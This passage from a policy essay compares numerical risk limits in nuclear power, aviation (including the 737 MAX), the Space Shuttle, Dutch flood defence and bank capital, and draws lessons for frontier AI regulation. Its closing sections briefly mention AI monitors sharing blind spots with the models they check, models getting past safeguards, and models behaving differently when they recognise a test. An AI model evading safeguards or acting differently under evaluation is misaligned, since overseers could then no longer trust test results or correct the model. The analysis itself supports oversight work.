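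The American record is consistent with the target of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, but also with rates several times higher or lower. Many newer designs have an estimated core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years or less. By the rule of three, confirming that figure would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 15 times the world's experience so far. We can use the record to detect a badly wrong estimate, but confidence in the lowest estimates has to come from the engineering.

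### The British scheme

Britain's approach came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. The HSE did so a year later and in 2001 extended the scheme to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*.

A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public is normally unacceptable. Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and regulators don't usually press for further reductions. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting any available safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This legal duty still applies below 1 in a million, but few measures are worth their cost there.

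For example, suppose a new valve would halve the chance of an accident that kills 100 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year. Over 40 years it would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. A valve that cost £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a cost is "grossly disproportionate" only when it is more than three times the benefit, the operator has to install the valve.

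This duty can settle some decisions that a range of probabilities leaves open. In the invented AI example, suppose a safeguard costs 0.01 units and halves the risk of a catastrophe costing 1,000. Even at the most optimistic estimate of that risk, 1 in 100,000, the safeguard's expected benefit is 0.005 units, so it costs only twice what it is worth. Every expert would therefore have to agree that the company must adopt it, whether or not the release as a whole is acceptable.

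The HSE added a criterion for large accidents, based on a study of the chemical and oil plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Under this criterion, an accident at a single installation that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The death threshold is almost the same as in California's AI law, but the British criterion includes a probability and applies to one site at a time.

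The lower limit has proved more controversial than the upper one. A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the duty to reduce risk had become a "ratchet". One of its main examples is the radiation dose below which the nuclear regulator stops asking for improvements in normal operation. That dose is 0.02 millisieverts a year, which corresponds to a 1 in a million chance of fatal cancer under the standard model, in which each sievert of exposure adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk. A transatlantic flight delivers about four times the regulator's threshold, and the average person in Britain receives over 100 times the threshold each year, almost all from natural sources and medicine.

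The taskforce wanted cheaper and faster construction, so it had a reason to look for excess in regulation. Its arithmetic is still persuasive, because a figure that regulators were meant to use as a stopping point had become a target that companies felt obliged to meet. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers kept the scheme and the legal dose limits but ordered a review of the numerical guidance. They also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law.

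In July the Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR (2026), proposed renaming its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators". Its "Basic Safety Objectives", including the 0.02 millisieverts, would become "Regulatory Focus Levels". ONR planned to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

### One in a billion per flight-hour

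Aviation regulators derived their best-known limit from the accident record. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they aimed for at most one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

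The figure of 100 was arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures and each just met its limit, systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, which was the earlier rate for all causes combined. But regulators can check the total accident rate from system failures. If airliners fly 50 million hours a year, the target allows about five such accidents a year, so a much worse record would be obvious within a few years.

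The limit covers equipment such as flight controls and hydraulics. It doesn't cover bad weather, sabotage or pilot error, although engineers have to make assumptions about how pilots will respond when equipment fails. A accompanying rule prohibits any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so engineers cannot meet it just by using an extremely reliable part.

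Software needs different treatment because it doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code is present in every copy, so a second computer running the same program offers no protection against it. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can run enough tests to verify a failure rate of 1 in a billion. Regulators therefore assign each program a level according to the worst result of its failure, and the level determines how rigorously engineers must develop it. The usual standard, DO-178C, lists the objectives the engineers have to meet.

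| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight-hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | None | E | 0 |

Engineers have to trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and someone other than the programmer has to check much of the work. None of this proves that a level A program fails less than once in a billion hours. Capability thresholds for AI also trigger safeguards without requiring a probability estimate. But aviation's safeguards rest on decades of experience with programs whose intended behaviour engineers can write down in full, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model.

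### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every limit in the table depends on someone first judging how bad a failure would be. Boeing gave its 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds.

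A "major" failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and the rules allow a single fault to cause it. A design that relies on one sensor can meet that limit, so it could be deadly even if the calculation was correct. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the single-failure rule would have forbidden the design however reliable the sensor was.

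In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The program pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew dealt with several alarms, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people. The fleet had flown very roughly a million hours by then. If catastrophic failures occurred at the maximum rate allowed, the chance of even one such crash in that many hours would be about 1 in 1,000.

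Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots' reactions. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had also left out the alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. The company had increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without raising the classification. The software did what its specification required, so even level A development might not have prevented the crashes.

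After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. It reminded pilots of the correct procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash happened less than five months after the first. Regulators had a numerical estimate of the danger this time, but they did not ground the aircraft in response.

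An AI developer could make the same kind of error by assuming that its staff will notice a misbehaving model and stop it in time. The developer might accurately estimate how often the model misbehaves but still greatly underestimate the risk if its staff are slow to respond.

### What AI has besides a number

Nuclear power and aviation don't rely on probabilities alone. Reactors have several barriers between the fuel and the public, and at Three Mile Island the last barrier held. AI developers also use layers of protection, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and monitoring its users. But nobody knows how often these layers fail together. A monitor built from the model it checks may miss the same things as that model. Failures can also go unnoticed, as when Anthropic's biological filters were off for some conversations for eleven months before the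 company noticed.

Engineers also leave margins for what they do not know. An aircraft's wing has to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can check this by bending a real wing. The European Code of Practice requires a safety margin for AI, but developers have no equivalent way to measure how far a test score is from a catastrophe.

The NRC stations inspectors permanently at American nuclear plants. Even after the NRC (2026) streamlined its inspections in March, it supervises those plants much more closely than anyone supervises AI developers. The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, and outside groups such as METR get brief access, but Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies is not yet law. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the evaluators' independence would matter, since the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification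 to Boeing's own employees.

Incident reports help only if they reach the right people. In 1977 the same kind of relief valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up an institute to share such experience. In aviation, American pilots and mechanics have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976.

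AI has the beginnings of such a system. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and Anthropic found its three intrusions after OpenAI's disclosure led it to recheck old tests. But a reactor or an airliner stays in service for decades, so the lessons from one incident can improve hundreds of nearly identical machines. AI companies often replace their leading models within months, and the next model may fail in a different way.

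## Numerical limits in spaceflight, flood defence and banking

Some fields set numerical limits without the long, steady record that reactors and airliners have. The Space Shuttle flew only 135 times, Dutch dikes have to withstand floods that nobody has seen, and banks change their business in response to regulators' limits. NASA's early figures for the Shuttle were badly wrong and the banking standard failed in a crisis, but the Dutch standard has guided dike building for more than sixty years.

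### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman later reported that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

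Feynman found that officials had treated past success as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, the same kind of seal that later failed on Challenger. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning rather than proof of a safety margin.

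Other analysts had already produced much higher estimates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, collects these along with later ones. The Shuttle's design changed over the years, so the estimates do not all describe the same version.

| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
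| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house risk assessment, of limited scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, but without combining the parts |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessments |
| 2011, looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 | Full assessment, with knowledge of both Shuttle accidents |

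The last estimate came from a NASA study that applied thirty years of experience to the early Shuttle. A news report on the study, copied on the forum collectSPACE, gave the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's final flight. Even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

The flight record alone could not have shown this. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 10 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss was 0.9²⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.8 per cent. If it was 1 in 100, the chance was 0.99²⁴ × 0.01, which is also about 0.8 per cent. The record was strong evidence against the managers' figure but did not favour 1 in 10 over 1 in 100, or the reverse. NASA arrived at 1 in 10 by learning how the Shuttle could fail and adding those failures to its model.

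NASA learned this mainly from the two accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimates that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes of the risk, and fell sharply only after the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. Changes could also make the Shuttle more dangerous. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, more debris struck the Shuttle and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent.

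### A contract limit of 1 in 270

NASA's contracts for the capsules that replaced the Shuttle limited the risk of an accident that killed or seriously injured a crew member. It had to be at most 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission to the International Space Station, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. The Shuttle's estimated risk at its retirement was 1 in 90, and Boeing and SpaceX at first struggled to reduce the risk to a third of that. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* describes the concern among NASA's safety advisers.

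The launch and the return each had a limit of 1 in 500. Two phases that only just met these limits would add up to 1 in 250, so a company had to do better in at least one of them. In an interview with Boing Boing (2011), a programme spokesperson said that NASA did not want companies to use a very safe launch as a reason to protect the crew less. Space debris, which can damage a capsule during its months in orbit, contributed most to the overall figure.

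Congress's audit office, GAO, records that NASA documented Boeing's compliance with the limit in August 2019 and SpaceX's in March 2020. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that propulsion failures caused a temporary loss of control when Boeing's Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. The two astronauts reached the station but returned in a SpaceX capsule. NASA took 21 months to put the flight in its most serious class of mishap.

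NASA's inspector general concluded in *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of parts that had flown before. A near miss does not disprove a risk of 1 in 270, but it is more likely if the true risk is higher. SpaceX's twelve crewed missions without a loss cannot confirm the figure, because they show only that the risk per mission is probably below 22 per cent.

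In March 2026, NASA declined to give a risk figure for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) quotes John Honeycutt, chair of the mission's management team, as saying of such estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean." He pointed out that NASA's models rank debris as the greatest danger to astronauts, although both Shuttle accidents began during launch. NASA still uses risk limits for the programme. Its inspector general's report gives them as 1 in 30 for a whole Moon landing mission and 1 in 40 for the lunar part, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*.

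### A margin for what the analysis misses

Risk calculations usually underestimate how often new rockets fail. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that analysts typically model a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have exposed its early faults. Benjamin and colleagues found that, across 19 launch systems, about 28 per cent of each system's first five launches failed, compared with 7 per cent of all launches.

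Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, propose allowing for the difference in advance. NASA sets a threshold for the total risk it will tolerate on early flights and a stricter goal for the long run. Analysts can calculate the risk only from accidents they have thought of, so NASA would subtract a margin for risks that are unknown or underappreciated:

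allowed calculated risk = threshold − margin.

Both Shuttle accidents had causes that engineers knew about but greatly underestimated. They knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could hit the wing. Just before Challenger's last flight, the total risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, so the margin added to the calculated risk should have been about four times that risk.

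Benjamin and colleagues suggest choosing this multiple according to how an organisation works. If the multiple is *m*, the calculated risk can be at most the threshold divided by 1 + *m*. The last column applies this to a threshold of 1 in 270.

| Conditions | Margin, as a multiple of calculated risk | Highest calculated risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with a stable failure rate | 0 | 1 in 270 |
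| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 1 | 1 in 540 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | About 2 | 1 in 810 |
| The same, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | About 4 | 1 in 1,350 |
| Extreme time pressure, safety well behind, technology far beyond experience | Up to 9 | 1 in 2,700 |

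AI companies are building new technology in a race with each other, so most would probably belong in the last two rows. With the limit of 1 in 1,000 from the invented example, their calculated risk could then be at most 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. But the multiples come mainly from rockets, and they apply only to thorough calculations that agree with experience of similar systems, which doesn't exist for an AI catastrophe. The margin would also have been too small to correct the Shuttle managers' estimate, which was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

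Under the proposal, the builder has to show that its calculated risk is within the limit, but the organisation above it sets the margin. The builder therefore cannot make its own product pass by assuming that it has overlooked very little.

### The Dutch flood standard

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The government appointed the Delta Committee to advise on how to prevent another flood. At Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, the water had reached 3.85 metres above the national reference level, which is close to mean sea level. Records there went back only to the late nineteenth century, so the committee could not tell directly from them how high the water might rise once in thousands of years.

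The committee extrapolated from records of past storm tides. In 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder had plotted how often storm tides reached each height and found that the frequencies lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending the line beyond the records gives a level like that of 1953 about once in 300 years and a level of 5 metres about once in 10,000 years. A flood level 75 centimetres higher is about ten times rarer.

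In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig compares the cost of raising a dike with the losses it would prevent over time. It pays to keep raising the dike until the next centimetre costs more than the expected damage it avoids. For central Holland, the Delta Committee's calculations pointed to a yearly chance of flooding of about 1 in 125,000. The committee recommended dikes that could safely withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, and expected them to hold against somewhat higher water too. Less populated coasts got a standard of 1 in 4,000.

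Nobody can verify the 1 in 10,000 figure directly, because by the rule of three that would take about 30,000 years without such a storm. The figure also depends on the slope of the line. Water would reach 5 metres about once in 4,200 years if each extra metre made a level ten times rarer, and about once in 25,000 years if each extra 60 centimetres did.

This sixfold range matters much less to a dike builder than to a statistician, because on the committee's line a tenfold error in the probability corresponds to 75 centimetres of dike. Engineers can add that much height as a precaution, at a cost that a country can calculate and afford. Surveyors can then check that the dike has the required height, even though they cannot check the probability. AI developers cannot measure their safety margins this way.

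Engineers can also use smaller floods to correct the estimate. In 1995, high water on the Rhine and Meuse forced about 250,000 people from their homes. Engineers had designed the Rhine dikes to withstand a flow of 15,000 cubic metres per second, which they expected once in 1,250 years. After including the floods of 1993 and 1995, they raised their estimate of that flow to 16,000. The standard stayed at 1 in 1,250, but meeting it now required stronger dikes. Meteorologists have also used thousands of simulated storms to check the extrapolation at sea, though this helps only if the simulations reproduce extreme storms correctly.

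The old standards had a more basic weakness because they set the probability of a water level rather than of a flood. Water that never reaches the top of a dike can still seep underneath and wash away the sand that supports it. A national study found that such failures made flooding much more likely in some river areas than the standards suggested. Standards based on water levels also gave no estimate of how many people would die.

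The standards adopted in 2017 therefore limit the probability that a stretch of dike fails. They start from the requirement that, by 2050, nobody living behind a dike should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. If a flood would kill 1 in 100 of the people in an area, after allowing for evacuation, the dike's chance of failing may be at most 1 in 1,000 per year. The standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people at once or where a cost-benefit analysis justifies more protection. Most of the standards lie between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 per year.

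The economic analysis also prevented unnecessary spending. In 2008, a government committee had proposed making every flood protection standard ten times stricter. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (2014) found that this was worthwhile in only three regions, and that concentrating on those would save about €7.8 billion. Dutch planners could change what the standards measured because they had a physical model of how dikes fail and where the water would go.

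### A one-in-a-thousand-year standard for banks

A bank's capital is money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimum levels. Its 2004 rules, Basel II, allowed large banks to use their own models of credit risk. The target was enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.9 per cent probability, so losses should exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years.

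Nobody has a thousand years of banking data, and banks could estimate how often borrowers default from as few as five. The formula bridges the gap by assuming that all loans depend partly on one shared factor, the state of the economy. If a loan defaults with probability *p* in an average year, the share of loans that default in the one-in-a-thousand year is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) + 3.09√ρ) / √(1 − ρ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, 3.09 is the value that a draw from the bell curve exceeds once in a thousand times, and ρ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. With *p* at 1 per cent, the share is about 8 per cent if ρ is 0.1, 15 per cent if ρ is 0.2 and 22 per cent if ρ is 0.3. Regulators chose ρ themselves, between 0.12 and 0.24 for most company loans. Data from a few calm years contain little information about which value will hold in a crisis.

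Between 2007 and 2009, dozens of the world's largest banks failed or needed rescuing. The crisis was an imperfect test of Basel II, which came fully into force in Europe only in 2008 and did not yet apply to American commercial banks. But banks had used similar models to estimate trading losses since the 1990s. In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that markets had moved by 25 standard deviations several days in a row, which should practically never happen if market movements follow a bell curve.

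The history of banking crises suggests that banks fail more often than the intended limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. The Basel Committee itself reported in 2010 that countries had suffered a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average. Even if each crisis brought down only a tenth of a country's banks, each bank's yearly chance of failure would be between 1 in 250 and 1 in 200, four to five times the limit. A single crisis would not be enough to show this, because banks tend to fail together and the crisis might have fallen in the one year in a thousand that the limit allows.

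Banks also had reasons to make their risks look small. Under American rules before the crisis, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage-backed securities. Banks bought huge amounts of these securities, and the companies that issued them paid the agencies that rated them.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German banks by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, found that after the reform, the banks' models predicted fewer defaults than occurred. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The models were also difficult to check independently. In 2013, the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their answers differed so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent could have reported anything from 8 to 12 per cent.

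### Simple ratios against complex models

Some regulators concluded that a cruder measure would work better. The *leverage ratio* is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with no adjustment for how risky the assets are. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England tested it in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), using about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. They found that a low leverage ratio before the crisis was a statistically significant predictor of failure, while a low risk-weighted capital ratio, the measure at the centre of the Basel rules, was not.

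In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), Aikman, Galesic and colleagues used 116 banks of the same size to build a decision tree with only four questions. It flagged any bank whose leverage ratio was below 4.1 per cent, and used the bank's market value and sources of funding to sort the rest. The tree flagged 82 per cent of the banks that later failed, but also half of those that survived. It performed about as well as more complicated statistical models, and anyone could see why a bank was flagged. For example, the Swiss bank UBS looked strong by its risk-weighted ratio but had a very low leverage ratio, and needed a state rescue in 2008.

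Simple rules can outperform complex ones because a model with many parameters needs a lot of data to estimate them. With too little, it fits chance patterns in past data that will not recur. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) estimated that an investor choosing among 25 assets would need about 3,000 months of data before a standard optimising method reliably beat splitting the money equally.

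The banking evidence is limited because all the failures came from one crisis, so the 116 banks are far from 116 independent tests, and because Aikman and colleagues chose their cut-offs knowing which banks had failed. More seriously, banks can game simple ratios too. If every asset needs the same capital, a bank has a reason to replace safe assets with risky ones that pay more. Lehman Brothers made its leverage look lower at the end of a quarter in 2008 by using a device called Repo 105 to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet.

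The leverage ratio may also have predicted failure well partly because most of the banks outside North America did not yet have to meet a limit on it. Once regulators impose one, banks will adjust, and the ratio may predict failure less well. The Basel Committee now backs up its risk-weighted rules with a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent, so a bank has to manipulate two quite different numbers to escape both.

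### Where frontier AI fits

In spaceflight, flood defence and banking, the usefulness of a limit depended on how quickly people found errors, how much the system changed and what whoever made the estimate stood to gain.

| Field | Feedback | Stability | Estimator's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | Few flights, but detailed data from each | Mostly fixed designs, though changes can add dangers | NASA and its contractors want to launch |
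| Dutch flood defence | Daily water levels and occasional severe storms | Slow changes in sea level and climate | Public engineers gain little from a low estimate |
| Bank capital | Constant data on small losses, but rare crises | Banks respond to the rules | A low estimate lets a bank hold less capital |
| Frontier AI | Constant data on small failures, none on catastrophes | New models within months | A low estimate lets a developer release its model |

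The Dutch could extrapolate from smaller storm surges because a 5-metre surge has much the same causes as a 3-metre one. AI developers have plenty of data on ordinary failures, but a catastrophe might involve abilities that earlier models did not have, in which case extrapolating from small incidents would not predict it. Incidents are still useful as warnings. When a model gets past a safeguard without causing harm, a developer can take the lack of harm as evidence of safety, as NASA's managers did with the eroded O-rings, or treat the failure as a sign that something is wrong, as Feynman thought they should have.

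The risk from AI is closer to banking risk than to flood risk in its stability, because criminals adapt to a model's safeguards in a way that floods do not adapt to dikes. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Rapid replacement of models makes the risk even less stable. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of a new launch system typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each fault that appeared. An AI company may replace its model before learning as much about the model's faults. It could keep more of its evidence relevant by changing less at a time, as the builders of the American Delta rocket did. They replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor, so Delta had few unknown faults when it first flew.

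AI developers also have much the same interest in a low estimate as banks. Regulators could borrow the Basel Committee's test and ask several AI companies to estimate the risk from the same hypothetical model, given the same test results and safeguards. None of them would have a product at stake, so any large differences would come from their methods.
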